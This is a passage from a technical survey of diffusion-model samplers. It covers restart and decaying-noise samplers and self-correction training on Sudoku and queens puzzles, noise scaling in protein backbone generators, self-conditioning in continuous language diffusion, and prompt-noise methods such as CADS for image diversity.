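Constant and decaying matched noise are equivalent in theory, but switching from constant to decaying noise raised validity on the 21-clue puzzles from 21% to 81%. The best setting kept the noise strong for the first 70% of the run and then lowered it steadily to zero. Decaying noise probably did better because it can be much stronger early on, while constant noise has to be weak enough for the last steps to settle. With constant noise, the numbers in each cell of the finished grids were typically about 0.1 away from an exact 0 or 1, which is rarely enough to change the digit, so leftover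 noise was not the main problem.

Decaying noise needs careful tuning. On validation puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, with noise that began to decay 80% of the way through the run, validity was 17.7% at a noise strength of 14 and 1.0% at a strength of 20. The restart sampler has no setting for noise strength or for when decay begins.

On the 21-clue puzzles, DDPM's validity stayed near 30% as the number of steps rose from 200 to 5,000. The restart sampler's validity rose from 49% with 25 steps to 95% with 200, and it solved practically every puzzle with 1,000. Multiplying the variance of DDPM's noise lowered validity when the noise became too weak or too strong, and even the best multiplier left validity far below that of the best restart setting.

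Restarts also helped with other ways of representing the digits. One existing model generates Sudoku grids as pictures of handwritten digits. Drozdova and colleagues changed only its sampler, and validity on hard puzzles rose from 0.8% to 65.7%. The model's original developers had varied the order in which it filled the cells, and their best result was 51.6%.

An earlier study by Drozdova varied the noise strength when generating grids without any clues. A network trained to predict the score produced valid grids 0.03% of the time with the deterministic sampler and 11.7% of the time with constant matched noise at the best strength tested. Runs settled early on invalid grids when there was too little noise and never settled when there was too much. Noise helped only when the network supplied a good score. When Drozdova calculated the score from a network trained to predict velocities, at most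 0.5% of grids were valid.

The same study also tried reducing the noise, but not the pull, as the run progressed. Validity rose from 11.7% to 13.3%, a small gain but well beyond sampling error with 25,000 grids per setting. Because the noise no longer matches the pull, the sampler would not reproduce the data distribution even with an exact score, so Drozdova describes it as a guided search.

### How an old error survives

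The average next state under DDPM mixes the clean prediction D with the current state x, as (1 − f)D + fx, where f = (σ′/σ)². With the 200-step schedule from the Sudoku experiments, f is about 0.97 halfway through the run. Suppose the clean prediction for one cell favours the right digit over a wrong one by 0.2, but the current state favours the wrong digit by 0.3. The average next state still favours the wrong digit, by 0.97 × 0.3 − 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.285. A restart is centred on the clean prediction, so it favours the right digit.

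Drozdova and colleagues compared these two centres throughout their Sudoku runs, using the same state and clean prediction for both. When only one centre gave a valid grid, it was much more often the restart's than DDPM's.

This comparison cannot fully explain why DDPM's final grids are invalid. At the last step σ′ is zero, so DDPM returns the clean prediction too. A wrong digit in the state can therefore spoil the result only by affecting the denoiser's later predictions. Drozdova and colleagues also found that the denoiser predicted valid grids much less often during DDPM runs than during restart runs.

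They attribute this to a mismatch between training and sampling. The denoiser is trained on noisy versions of valid grids, but during sampling it also receives noisy versions of its own invalid guesses, which ordinary training doesn't teach it to correct. DDPM keeps each run close to such a state for many steps, so the denoiser repeatedly receives the same misleading input. Each restart changes the noise completely, which gives the denoiser a different input.

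Restarts can also discard a correct answer. In 62% of the failed restart runs on Sudoku-Extreme, the clean prediction was a valid solution at some point. A program could check each clean prediction and stop at the first valid one. If the 62% applies to the network that solved 26% of puzzles in one try, stopping early would have raised that figure to about 72%. Stopping early would not have helped with the queens, because in a test batch of 256 runs, no failed run had predicted a valid board at any step.

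### Training on the network's own guesses

Self-correction training, which Drozdova and colleagues introduce, addresses the same mismatch by changing the training inputs:

1. Add noise to a valid grid and let the network predict the clean grid.
2. Add a smaller or equal amount of fresh noise to that prediction, including any mistakes in it.
3. Train the network to recover the original valid grid from the result.

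The training objective also retains a small amount of ordinary denoising. Each training step takes about 43% more compute, but sampling compute is unchanged.

| Sampler, after self-correction training | Sudoku, 21 clues | Sudoku-Extreme, one try | 14 queens | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 79% | 22% | 14% | 68% |
| DDPM | 87% | 22% | 26% | 77% |
| Constant matched noise | 82% | 21% | 22% | 68% |
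| Decaying matched noise | 98% | 53% | 47% | 80% |
| Restart | 98% | 49% | 35% | 99% |

The standard samplers gained most on the 21-clue puzzles. On Sudoku-Extreme and the queens, decaying noise overtook restarts, so better training can change which sampler is best. But with decaying noise, self-correction training lowered accuracy on the graph task from 89% to 80%. In a single experiment on 30-by-30 mazes, the share of runs that found a valid path fell from 13.1% to 7.1% with DDPM after this training, but rose from 40.8% to 90.5% with restarts.

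The improvement depends on the kind of mistakes in the training inputs. In a separate test on 21-clue puzzles, ordinary training gave DDPM a validity of 34.5%. Replacing a random 20% of the digits during training raised it to 64.0%, and self-correction raised it to 78.2%. Adding extra Gaussian noise to the training inputs made little difference, and self-conditioning alone was also less effective than self-correction. Training on states from longer sampling runs did not improve on the simple version with one prediction.

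For comparison, Drozdova and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model of similar size, which fills in digits directly instead of denoising numbers. It solved essentially all of the 21-clue puzzles when it filled in its most confident predictions first, but only 24% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The self-corrected continuous model with decaying noise solved 53%.

### Are the valid grids varied?

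At least 99.7% of the valid Sudoku grids were distinct for every sampler and both kinds of training in the ordinary test batches, where the clues differ from puzzle to puzzle. When half of the queens were given, DDPM's uniqueness was about 97%.

On the 14-queens problem, the share of all solutions found depended on both the sampler and the training. Sampling with decaying noise found 20.0% with ordinary training and 44.8% with self-correction, while sampling with restarts found 24.6% and 33.8%. The share was about the same for solutions in the training set as for the rest, so the network was not just repeating its training data.

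Restarts may favour some boards over others. With ordinary training, they produced valid boards in about 25% of draws in the main test. A sampler with the same validity that drew every valid board equally often would have found about 29% of the solutions in 500,000 draws, while restarts found 24.6%. The difference is modest, and the comparison assumes that validity was the same in both tests.

In the earlier test on Sudoku puzzles with several completions, the network found 139 of the 297 completions with ordinary training and the same number with self-correction. It found an average of 2.8 out of 5.9 completions per puzzle, so training towards one target grid at a time did not limit it to one answer. The experiment used only restarts, so it does not show whether the network or the sampler is responsible for the missing completions. Running the same puzzles with decaying matched noise would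 help to separate the two causes.

### What ten tries at a puzzle reveal

With ordinary training, restarts solved 26% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in one try and 64% in at least one of ten tries. If every try on every puzzle had an independent 26% chance of success, ten tries would solve

1 − 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 95%

of the puzzles. The shortfall might look like evidence that the sampler keeps producing the same grids, but differences in difficulty between puzzles are enough to cause it. Suppose the network can never solve 35% of the puzzles and has a 40% chance per try on each of the others. Its success rate in one try is 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%. In ten tries it is 0.65 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 65%, almost exactly what Drozdova and colleagues measured. The tries in this example are completely independent.

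Runs on the same puzzle with fresh random noise are independent whether or not their outputs are varied, so the average falls below 95% only because the chance of success differs between puzzles. When that chance is low, the runs may be failing in many different ways or all ending at the same wrong grid. Only the second case is a lack of diversity. The success rate can be the same in both cases, but comparing the failed grids from repeated runs on one puzzle would show which one occurred.

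Self-correction raised the restart results to 49% of puzzles solved in one try and 84% in ten. If every puzzle had the same 49% chance of being solved on each try, ten tries would have solved 99.9% of them, so some puzzles must still have been much harder to solve than others.

### How much noise to keep in proteins

Cheng and colleagues varied the noise scale in GPFlow, which generates protein backbones and chooses their length as it goes. The results below are for a version trained on experimentally determined structures. Diversity is the number of clusters of designable backbones divided by the number of designable backbones. The last column is the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a generated backbone and its closest match in the Protein Data Bank.

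| Noise scale γ | Designable | Diversity | Similarity to closest known structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97.7% | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 96.1% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Lowering the noise scale from 0.5 to 0.35 raised designability by 13.5 percentage points and reduced diversity by about two-fifths. Lowering it further to 0.3 added only 1.6 points, which could be sampling error with about 500 backbones per setting. Diversity did not fall any further, but the backbones became more similar to known proteins, which the diversity score does not measure.

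The number of steps also affects designability and diversity. At a noise scale of 0.35, increasing the steps from 200 to 400 raised designability from 89.3% to 96.1% but lowered diversity from 0.33 to 0.26. With 800 steps, designability was 95.7% and diversity fell to 0.22. More steps bring a sampler closer to the distribution that its update implies. When the noise is scaled down, that distribution is narrower than the data distribution, so taking more steps can reduce diversity.

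Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPID*, combined shrunken noise with restarts. They used distillation, in which a fast network learns to imitate a slow model, to make a protein generator that needs only 16 steps. Its update is

x′ = G + γσ′z

where G is the fast network's output, which is meant to be a finished backbone rather than an average of possible ones. With γ = 1, only 28.2% of the backbones were designable. With γ = 0.45, 94.4% were, about the same as the original model achieved with 400 steps.

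This gain depended on the noise added between steps. A one-step version has no such noise to reduce, and only 0.4% of its backbones were designable. When Xie and colleagues reduced its starting noise instead, designability stayed at or near zero.

Noise scales, like guidance weights, need converting between papers. Xie and colleagues multiply the noise itself by γ, so a setting of 0.45 leaves 45% of the noise. Cheng and colleagues put γ inside the square root, where it multiplies the variance, so a setting of 0.3 leaves 55% of the noise. A γ of 0.45 in the first formula therefore corresponds to about 0.2 in the second. Xie and colleagues say their best value matches the one published for the original model. If that model used the formula with γ inside the square root, as Cheng and colleagues describe, the two models use different amounts of noise at the same value of γ.

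Xie and colleagues also found that lowering the noise scale γ raised designability only until a turning point, after which less noise stopped helping. The gain came with lower diversity and a weaker match between the generated set and known proteins. They chose γ = 0.45 after testing 500 backbones at each setting. At γ = 1, the fast generator matched the distribution of known proteins better than the original model did at its usual low noise scale, though far fewer of its backbones were designable.

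A limit like this is unsurprising. In the three-cluster example, removing all the noise sent every run to the middle cluster. Very low noise may similarly draw a protein model's runs towards a few average shapes, and an average of several folds may not itself be a protein that would fold.

### Why puzzles need more noise and proteins less

Strong early noise made Sudoku grids correct more often, while weaker noise did the same for proteins. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments changed different things. In the Sudoku experiments with decaying noise, the pull towards the clean prediction grew along with the noise, whereas the protein experiments reduced the noise without changing the pull.

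The tasks also fail in different ways. An invalid Sudoku grid contains wrong digits, and correcting one requires a large change, from one digit to another. Strong early noise makes such changes possible, and rounding removes any small errors left at the end. Protein backbones are not rounded, so small errors left by noise stay in the output, and Xie and colleagues point out that small geometric errors can easily make a backbone undesignable.

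The test that multiplied DDPM's noise supports this explanation, because shrinking the noise did not have the same effect on Sudoku as it does on proteins. The reverse has not been tested as directly. The protein experiments used one noise scale for the whole run, so they don't show whether stronger noise early on would also help proteins if it faded before the fine details formed.

Images can fail by having the wrong composition or poor detail. Drozdova and colleagues do not recommend restarts for ordinary image generation, because repeatedly replacing the state with a clean prediction may remove texture and other fine variation. The Gaussian example shows that some of this loss would occur even with a perfect network.

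## Using self-conditioning

Most of the samplers above use each clean prediction only once, to update the state. Self-conditioning also passes the prediction to the denoiser as an extra input at the next step, so the network can revise it instead of starting over. The technique is standard in diffusion models for text. The feedback loop it creates can make text more fluent or more repetitive, and can seriously degrade the output when a run has very few steps.

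### Training the denoiser on its own draft

The method comes from *Analog Bits*, a 2022 paper by Ting Chen, Ruixiang Zhang and Geoffrey Hinton. They wrote discrete data as strings of bits and treated each bit as a real number, so that they could add ordinary Gaussian noise to it. They also gave the denoiser a second input c alongside the noisy state x. Write D(x, c) for its prediction, and ∅ for an empty c. One training step then goes as follows:

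1. Add noise to a real item y to get x.
2. With probability 1 − p, leave c empty and train the network to predict y from x as usual.
3. Otherwise, run the network with c empty and copy its prediction into c. Then run it again with both inputs, and train this second output to match y.

Training treats the copied prediction as fixed data, so it does not adjust the first run to produce better drafts. The text model ELF (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) denoises the vectors that a pretrained language encoder assigns to a text, and turns them into words only at the last step. Hu, Qiu and colleagues set p to one half for ELF, and Li and colleagues use a quarter for ConvergeFlow. Leaving c empty the rest of the time teaches the network to work without a draft, as it must at the first step of sampling.

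After the first step, the sampler can fill c with either a fresh draft or a carried one. To make a fresh draft, it runs the network on the current state with c empty. It then runs the network again with that draft as c. This matches the training procedure exactly but takes two function evaluations per step. Most samplers use a carried draft, which is the prediction from the previous step, so they need only one evaluation per step.

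### Why a draft helps at all

A perfect denoiser would gain nothing from self-conditioning. In training, the draft c is a function of x, so it adds no information about y, and the best possible prediction is still E[y | x]. In sampling, a draft carried over from the previous step also adds nothing if sampling is exact, because the current state already contains everything the earlier, noisier state could reveal about the finished item. The benefit must come from the limits of real networks. A second run gives the network more computation, and the draft gives it a better starting point.

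In a toy problem with two positions, each 0 or 1, only 00 and 11 are valid and both are equally common. Using each position's own noisy value, a first run estimates the chance of a 1 as 0.8 for the first position and 0.4 for the second. A second run that receives both numbers can combine them to get the chance of 11, which is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73, so both positions should move to 0.73. Any reasonable network could do this in one run. But Sudoku has 81 cells and long chains of such deductions, and a small network may well have too few layers to finish them in one run.

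This is probably why self-conditioning matters more for text and puzzles than for photographs. A slightly over-bright pixel does little harm, and its value depends largely on nearby pixels, whereas a digit or word is either right or wrong and may depend on a clue at the other end of the grid or sentence.

Models with discrete states have a further reason to use self-conditioning. At each step, such a model samples words and discards their probabilities, so a word chosen at 51% looks the same in the next state as one chosen at 99%. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (Deschenaux, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) calls this information collapse and notes that discrete models rely on self-conditioning, or something like it, to carry their uncertainty forward. A perfect denoiser could recover the probabilities from the words, but a real one has to repeat the work of estimating them.

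### How deep a carried draft goes

A carried draft has a longer history than a fresh one. The previous prediction used the draft before it, which used the one before that. Li and colleagues point out that when steps are small, the state barely changes from one to the next, so carrying the draft is roughly the same as running the network many times on a single state:

D(x, D(x, D(x, …)))

With self-conditioning, increasing the number of steps, for example from 64 to 128, solves the sampling equation more accurately and passes each draft through the network more times at any given noise level.

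Suppose each run of the network halves the distance between the draft and some settled answer. Making a fresh draft and revising it once closes three-quarters of the distance, while carrying a draft through ten nearly identical states closes 99.9% of it. Getting closer helps only if the settled answer is good. Training doesn't ensure this, because the network was trained only on drafts made with an empty c, not on drafts that had already been through ten runs.

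The self-conditioning loop can cause repetition. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces repetitive text to a single dominant direction in the self-conditioning signal. Li and Xu (2026), in *Improving Few-Step Language Flows with Untied Self-Conditioning*, describe the remedy, which is to estimate that direction from generated runs and subtract it from the draft before the network receives it. Perplexity alone would not reveal the repetition, for the reasons given earlier.

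Li and colleagues make the depth an explicit setting instead. At each step they start with u₀ = D(x, ∅) and compute

u_k = D(x, u_{k−1})

for k = 1 to K, then use the last result to move the state. With K = 1 this is an ordinary fresh draft and its revision. Each step costs K + 1 evaluations. Its results depend less on the number of steps than those of carried drafts do, as one would expect once the two settings are separate.

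### Guidance without an outside condition

The formula for classifier-free guidance also works with the draft in place of a prompt:

D_guided = D(x, ∅) + w[D(x, c) − D(x, ∅)]

The draft has no effect at w = 0. Setting w to 1 gives ordinary self-conditioning, and a larger w exaggerates the change the draft produced. For example, if 0 and 1 stand for two candidate words and the draft moves a prediction from 0.6 to 0.7 at w = 1, then w = 3 moves it to 0.9, which is close to a definite choice of the second word.

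Hu and colleagues write the same rule in terms of velocities, as wv(x, c) + (1 − w)v(x, ∅). Each velocity is (D − x)/(1 − t) and the two weights sum to 1, so the x terms combine and the rule reduces to the formula above. ELF uses a carried draft, and Hu and colleagues train the network to output the guided prediction directly to avoid the second evaluation. ConvergeFlow uses a fresh draft and computes both predictions at every step.

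Guidance on the draft resembles prompt guidance only in form. A prompt adds information, so the conditional and unconditional predictions differ even for perfect networks, and their difference can be interpreted using Bayes' rule. Because a draft adds no information, a perfect network would make the same prediction with or without it, and w would have no effect. Guidance on the draft therefore depends entirely on the network's errors, which makes it similar to autoguidance, with the run without a draft as the weaker model. It helps if the second run corrects the first in the right direction but not far enough. If the second run only makes the prediction more confident, guidance increases that confidence further.

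Li and colleagues compared guidance on the draft with repeated refinement and with a control they call unconditional guidance, which multiplies every move of the sampler by 1 + g. They used a text model with about 130 million parameters, generated 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens at each setting, and fixed the total number of evaluations at 64 or 128. Guidance on the draft covered the widest range of perplexity and entropy and gave the best trade-off at low and medium entropy. Repeated refinement did better at high entropy but covered a narrower range.

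Unconditional guidance did the least. It mainly moved the sampler along the existing trade-off curve between correctness and diversity, and the case of a single Gaussian suggests why. If the data have standard deviation s and sampling starts at noise level σ_max, multiplying every update by 1 + g gives samples with standard deviation s(s/σ_max)^g. For s = 1, σ_max = 80 and g = 0.1, that is 65% of the correct spread, so guidance acts much like a lower temperature.

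Combining guidance with many refinements brought ConvergeFlow to a perplexity of 33.17 at an entropy of 5.44, the same entropy as its training text. LangFlow, an earlier model of about the same size, had a perplexity of 60.09 at 5.43, and ELF had 65.30 at 5.40. The sampler does not account for all of that gap, because Li and colleagues started from LangFlow's trained weights and trained them for another 175,000 steps with a different objective, which lowered perplexity by itself. The entropy reported is unigram entropy, which does not measure how much the texts differ from one another.

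### Spending the budget early or late

Li and colleagues then varied when refinement and guidance act. They divided both the number of refinements and the guidance strength by 1, 1 + √σ or 1 + σ, where σ is the noise level. The table shows the fraction of full strength that remains.

| Noise level | Constant | Divided by 1 + √σ | Divided by 1 + σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
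| 1/16 | 100% | 80% | 94% |

With equal compute, constant strength reached the lowest perplexity and the lowest entropy. Dividing the strength by 1 + σ, which concentrates it near the end of sampling, kept the most diversity, and dividing by 1 + √σ gave useful settings in between. In separate tests of each control, late-weighted schedules generally gave a better trade-off than constant ones, but with diminishing returns at high strength. Lowering perplexity further required strong guidance while the state was still noisy.

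This fits the earlier account of critical windows, but the three schedules differ in how finely they solve the sampling equation as well as in where they apply refinements. With eight refinements at every step, each step takes nine evaluations, so a limit of 64 evaluations allows only seven steps.

In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) tested ELF with strong guidance on the draft early, normal guidance in the middle and weak guidance late, then reversed the order. On 512 texts from the same seed, perplexity was 23.45 with strong guidance early and 26.48 with strong guidance late. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that early strength lowers perplexity. Li and colleagues also found that it lowers entropy, but comparing the two perplexities cannot show whether the same happens in ELF.

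The strong-early schedule barely improved on a constant weight. Over three seeds of 1,024 texts, ELF-B, the smallest ELF model, had a perplexity of 22.82 with the strong-early schedule and 22.99 with a constant weight of 5, a difference smaller than the variation of about 0.23 between seeds. Entropy was 5.135 in both cases. Lowering the constant weight from 5 to 3 had a larger effect, raising perplexity to 24.01 and entropy to 5.158. For ELF, the overall weight therefore matters more than a modest shift towards the start, provided the strength does not all move to the end.

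### Taking the draft away for three steps

Du and Ma also tested directly when the draft matters. They generated 256 texts with ELF-B in 32 steps, then repeated the runs with the same noise but interfered with the draft for three consecutive steps. They did this at seven points in the run and in three ways: removing the draft, freezing it so that the network kept receiving an old one, and shuffling the drafts so that each text received another's.

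Removal raised perplexity most in the middle of the run, by 7.0 with the window centred on step 16 and by 6.4 at step 20. Perplexity rose by only 1.7 at step 28 and barely changed at step 4. Without any interference, it was 24.47 in a companion test of the same size.

Most of the text is also settled in the middle steps. At step 0, only 1% of the network's predicted words match the finished text. The figure rises to 76% by step 20 and 90% by step 24. The difference between predictions with and without a draft peaks at steps 16 to 18. Before that, the network seems to make its first predictions without relying on the draft. When Du and Ma removed the draft from steps 0 to 5, 20.8% of the words matched at step 10, compared with 20.5% in ordinary runs.

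ELF applies its guidance through the draft, so an empty draft removes both the guidance and the earlier prediction. The rise of 7.0 may therefore overstate what ordinary self-conditioning contributes.

Freezing the draft for three steps never raised perplexity by more than 1.8, so an old draft works nearly as well as a new one over such a short stretch. This makes sense if the draft mainly preserves information about which words are still candidates. An old draft is less useful over a longer stretch. In the companion test, which covered steps 14 to 22, freezing the draft raised perplexity from 24.47 to 32.69, and removing it raised perplexity to 42.63.

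Shuffling, which gave each text another text's draft, lowered perplexity early in the run but raised it late. Early shuffling also sharply reduced entropy. In the longer window, perplexity fell to 21.18, lower than in the untouched runs, but entropy fell to 3.84 and 24% of four-word sequences were repeats. Shuffling at step 28 raised perplexity by 63.9. By then each state is specific to one text, and the network has too few steps left to reconcile it with another text's draft.

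These results don't imply that guidance on the draft should peak in the middle. Du and Ma removed an input that the network normally has, whereas guidance exaggerates that input's effect, and the best steps for exaggerating it may not be the steps where removing it does the most harm. The sweep does suggest that a sampler could skip fresh drafts in the first few steps without raising perplexity much.

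### One prediction, counted twice

Carried drafts work badly when a run has few steps. Li and Xu attribute this to a difference between training and sampling. In training, the state is a real item plus independent noise, so it can provide evidence against a mistaken draft. In sampling, the previous prediction has already moved the state towards itself, including its mistakes, and the network then receives that same prediction as the draft. The two inputs seem to support each other, although both reflect the same prediction.

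The overlap grows with step size. On flow matching's straight path, the step that starts halfway moves the state 3% of the way to the prediction if there are 64 equal steps, and 25% of the way if there are eight.

Li and Xu illustrate the harm with a Gaussian model. Let the true value y have variance 1. The state equals y plus an error with standard deviation 1, and the draft equals y plus an error with standard deviation 2. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is 4/9 of the state plus 1/9 of the draft, with an expected squared error of 0.44. Using the state alone gives 0.50, so the draft helps. Now let the errors have correlation ρ while the network keeps the weights it learned. The expected squared error becomes (36 + 16ρ)/81, which passes 0.50 at ρ = 0.28 and reaches 0.60 at ρ = 0.8. Beyond 0.28, using the draft is worse than using the state alone, although neither input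 has become less accurate. Above ρ = 0.5, the best weight on the draft would be negative.

A trained language model behaved the same way. Li and Xu varied only the dependence between draft and state, keeping the distribution of each unchanged. At eight evaluations, the best weight on the draft's contribution fell from 0.88 to 0.30 as the correlation rose from 0 to 1. Compared with no self-conditioning, full self-conditioning reduced the squared error by 8% when the correlation was 0 and increased it by 7% when the correlation was 1.

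The proposed remedy, untied self-conditioning, needs no retraining and no extra evaluations. The first of its two parts weakens the draft where it duplicates the state. The network's first layer multiplies the state by one matrix and the draft by another, then adds the results, so comparing the two matrices shows which directions both inputs share. If ρᵢ² measures the overlap along direction i, from 0 to 1, the method keeps a fraction 1 − aρᵢ² of the draft in that direction. With a = 0.5, the draft keeps 55% of its size in a direction with an overlap of 0.9 and 95% in a direction with an overlap of 0.1.

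The second part corrects the step. A sampler uses the prediction from the start of a step, but an exact step would use an average of the predictions along it. The method compares the current prediction with a running average of earlier ones to find which way the predictions are moving, then adds a scaled amount of that movement to the current prediction. Only the solver uses this corrected prediction, and the raw prediction still serves as the next draft.

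On LangFlow with eight evaluations, the two parts together cut perplexity from 531.2 to 61.6, while entropy moved closer to that of the training text. On ELF-B, they cut perplexity from 70.63 to 42.66. A separate test on ELF-B shows what each part contributed. The figures are perplexity, with unigram entropy in brackets.

| | Ordinary solver step | Corrected solver step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draft | 74.2 (5.27) | 50.0 (5.16) |
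| Draft with overlap reduced | 67.3 (5.23) | 45.6 (5.14) |

Most of the gain comes from the corrected step. Reducing the overlap lowers perplexity by about 9% either way, while correcting the step lowers it by about a third. Li and Xu present both problems as consequences of the same mismatch, but any sampler that evaluates the network once per step has the second problem, with or without self-conditioning. Heun's method also addresses it, but needs another network evaluation. The duplicated prediction therefore explains only a small part of the failure when sampling with few steps, at least on ELF-B.

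Lower variety also explains part of the gain. Entropy fell by 0.13 from the first cell of the table to the last. If the true entropy per token fell by the same amount, that alone would cut perplexity by 12%. The total drop was 38%.

The draft needs to be the raw prediction. When Li and Xu used the corrected prediction in the draft as well as the solver, perplexity rose to 334. The network can work with a somewhat outdated draft, as the freezing test showed, but not with one that the correction has made unlike anything it produced in training.

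A fresh draft would avoid the duplication because it comes from the current state, as in training. But it takes two evaluations per step, so a budget of eight allows only four steps, and coarser steps add their own errors. The untied sampler looks like the better choice when the budget is small. There is less reason to use it at 64 evaluations, although a language model judge still preferred its LangFlow texts in 77% of the comparisons that were not ties, down from 96% at eight evaluations.

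### Evidence from answers that a program can check

The results above from Li and colleagues, Du and Ma, and Li and Xu all rely on perplexity and unigram entropy, but perplexity does not measure validity. A judge's preference between two texts does not test correctness either. Results on puzzles and mathematics problems give firmer evidence, but there are fewer of them.

In the 21-clue Sudoku test described earlier, self-conditioning alone helped DDPM less than self-correction training did. A likely reason is that self-conditioning exposes the network to errors in the draft but not in the state.

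McDonald and Bartlett use the denoiser's input in another way, to impose a puzzle's clues. They write each item as a string of bits with values −1 and 1, as *Analog Bits* did. All such strings have the same length as vectors, which gives a useful identity. Given a noisy state x, the probability of an item y is proportional to p(y)exp(x·y/σ²). Favouring some bits by multiplying p(y) by exp(v·y) just adds v to x/σ², so

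D_favoured(x) = D(x + σ²v)

The ordinary denoiser gives the answer when evaluated at a shifted input. Unlike a draft, v adds information that the state lacks. Making v infinitely strong on certain bits fixes those bits as clues.

The shifted inputs can lie far outside the training data. With v = 1 on one bit, the shift is 4 at noise level 2, which is twice the noise level, and 100 at noise level 10, which is ten times the noise level. McDonald and Bartlett therefore rescale the coordinates at random during training, sometimes switching many of them off, so that the network also learns to predict from partial information. One network can then generate Sudoku grids and solve puzzles without a separate guidance term.

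Deschenaux and colleagues report accuracy with and without self-conditioning. In their simplex diffusion models, the state at each position is a list of probabilities over all tokens. The forward process draws this list at random around a mixture of the correct token and a uniform distribution, and a concentration setting controls how far the lists deviate from the mixture. At one extreme, every list assigns all its probability to a single token, which gives ordinary discrete diffusion. At the other, the lists match the mixture almost exactly, with small Gaussian fluctuations.

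On Sudoku, these models reached 99.1% with self-conditioning, against 99.3% for the best discrete diffusion model. Both scores are too close to 100% to show much about which approach is better. Differences are easier to see on TinyGSM, where models solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs and scores are lower. At a low temperature and 512 evaluations, the simplex model solved 49.0% of problems without self-conditioning, while a masked diffusion model solved 45.8% with it. Adding self-conditioning made the simplex model the most accurate of the diffusion models with 32 or more evaluations, and it reached 57% with about 8,000. An autoregressive model, which writes one token at a time, solved 62.6%.

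Deschenaux and colleagues attribute the strength of their models to states that carry uncertainty from step to step. The TinyGSM tests fit this explanation poorly because they used the highest value of a setting called churn. At that value, the sampler picks a token at each position from the denoiser's prediction and draws the next state afresh around it. The new state depends on the old one only through the chosen tokens, so a token chosen with 51% probability has the same effect on it as one chosen with 99%. Only the draft carries the probabilities forward, which may be why self-conditioning still helped. Repeating the test at low churn, with and without a draft, would show whether the state can carry that information instead.

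## Adding variety without losing validity

Most of the settings covered so far raise correctness but lose some variety. The methods in this section aim to add variety while losing little correctness. Lowering the guidance weight already adds variety without extra compute, so it is a fair benchmark. A method improves the trade-off only if it keeps more outputs correct than a lower guidance weight would at the same level of variety.

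### Adding noise to the prompt

Strong early guidance pulls runs towards similar images. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, weaken this pull by adding noise to the condition. A prompt or class label reaches the network as a list of numbers y, called its embedding. At each step, the sampler replaces y with

ŷ = √a y + s√(1 − a) n

where n is fresh Gaussian noise, s sets its strength, and a depends on the stage of the run. In the first steps a is 0, so the network receives only noise in place of the condition. It then rises steadily to 1 and stays there, so the last steps use the clean condition. The noise also changes the mean and spread of the embedding, and the sampler usually rescales them towards their original values. Rescaling makes sampling more stable but slightly less varied. CADS needs no retraining and no extra function evaluations.

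Sadat and colleagues compared sampling with and without CADS at high guidance weights of 4 to 9.

| Task | Recall without | Recall with | Precision without | Precision with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photographs from a pose | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, 256 by 256 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet, 512 by 512 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Faces of a given person | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
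| Stable Diffusion | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The fashion model was trained on only about 10,000 images and produced nearly the same picture every time for a given pose. CADS raised the model's Vendi score, the effective number of different images, from 1.04 to 2.31.

A lower guidance weight would also have raised recall and lowered precision, so the table alone does not show an outward shift. The best FIDs are stronger evidence. With CADS, an existing ImageNet model reached 1.70 at the smaller size and 2.31 at the larger, both records at the time, while using a higher guidance weight than usual. Sadat and colleagues also tried multiplying the guidance weight by a, so that the condition has no effect early in sampling but no noise is added to it. This increased variety less than CADS did. They think the extra randomness in the condition explains the difference.

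### Mixed results on newer models

CADS made images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 both less correct and less varied in a July 2026 comparison by Li, Aksan and colleagues. The VQA score, which measures how well images match the prompt, fell from 0.924 to 0.398, and the Vendi score, which measures variety, fell from 12.21 to 8.29. One possible reason is that too much noise makes the input to every run unlike any prompt, and the network responds to all such inputs in much the same way.

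Other tests on the medium-sized version of the same model found no collapse. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, CADS raised the Vendi score of four-image batches from 1.80 to 1.88 and barely changed the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, measured a 4% rise in the Vendi score and a 9% fall in a learned preference score. The settings probably matter more than the model here, and the usable range can be narrow. Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026), in *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance*, needed noise strengths between 0.05 and 0.08 on FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.2-klein, they found no setting that added variety while keeping the images matched to the prompt.

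Even on FLUX.1-dev, CADS increased variety but reduced prompt adherence. For a prompt about a chef's display of ingredients and pastries, it produced realistic photographs with no chef, and some showed burgers instead of pastries.

Liu and colleagues also tested prompt noise on a model they had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to score highly on a reward. Such training can remove most of a model's variety. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one standard method cut the Vendi score from 79 to 37. Adding prompt noise only at test time brought the fine-tuned model no noticeable gain, although CADS raised the original model's score from 79 to 83. Adding the noise during fine-tuning preserved more variety, even when the prompts were clean at test time. Prompt noise at test time may therefore help a sampler reach images that the model can still produce, but not restore those that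 training has removed.

A more selective method changes the prompt embedding only in directions where a small change strongly affects the image. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues, 2026) finds these directions by differentiating the denoiser's output with respect to the embedding. Each image in a batch gets its own direction, and the change fades during sampling. The derivatives take extra computation, but one set can be reused for any number of images.

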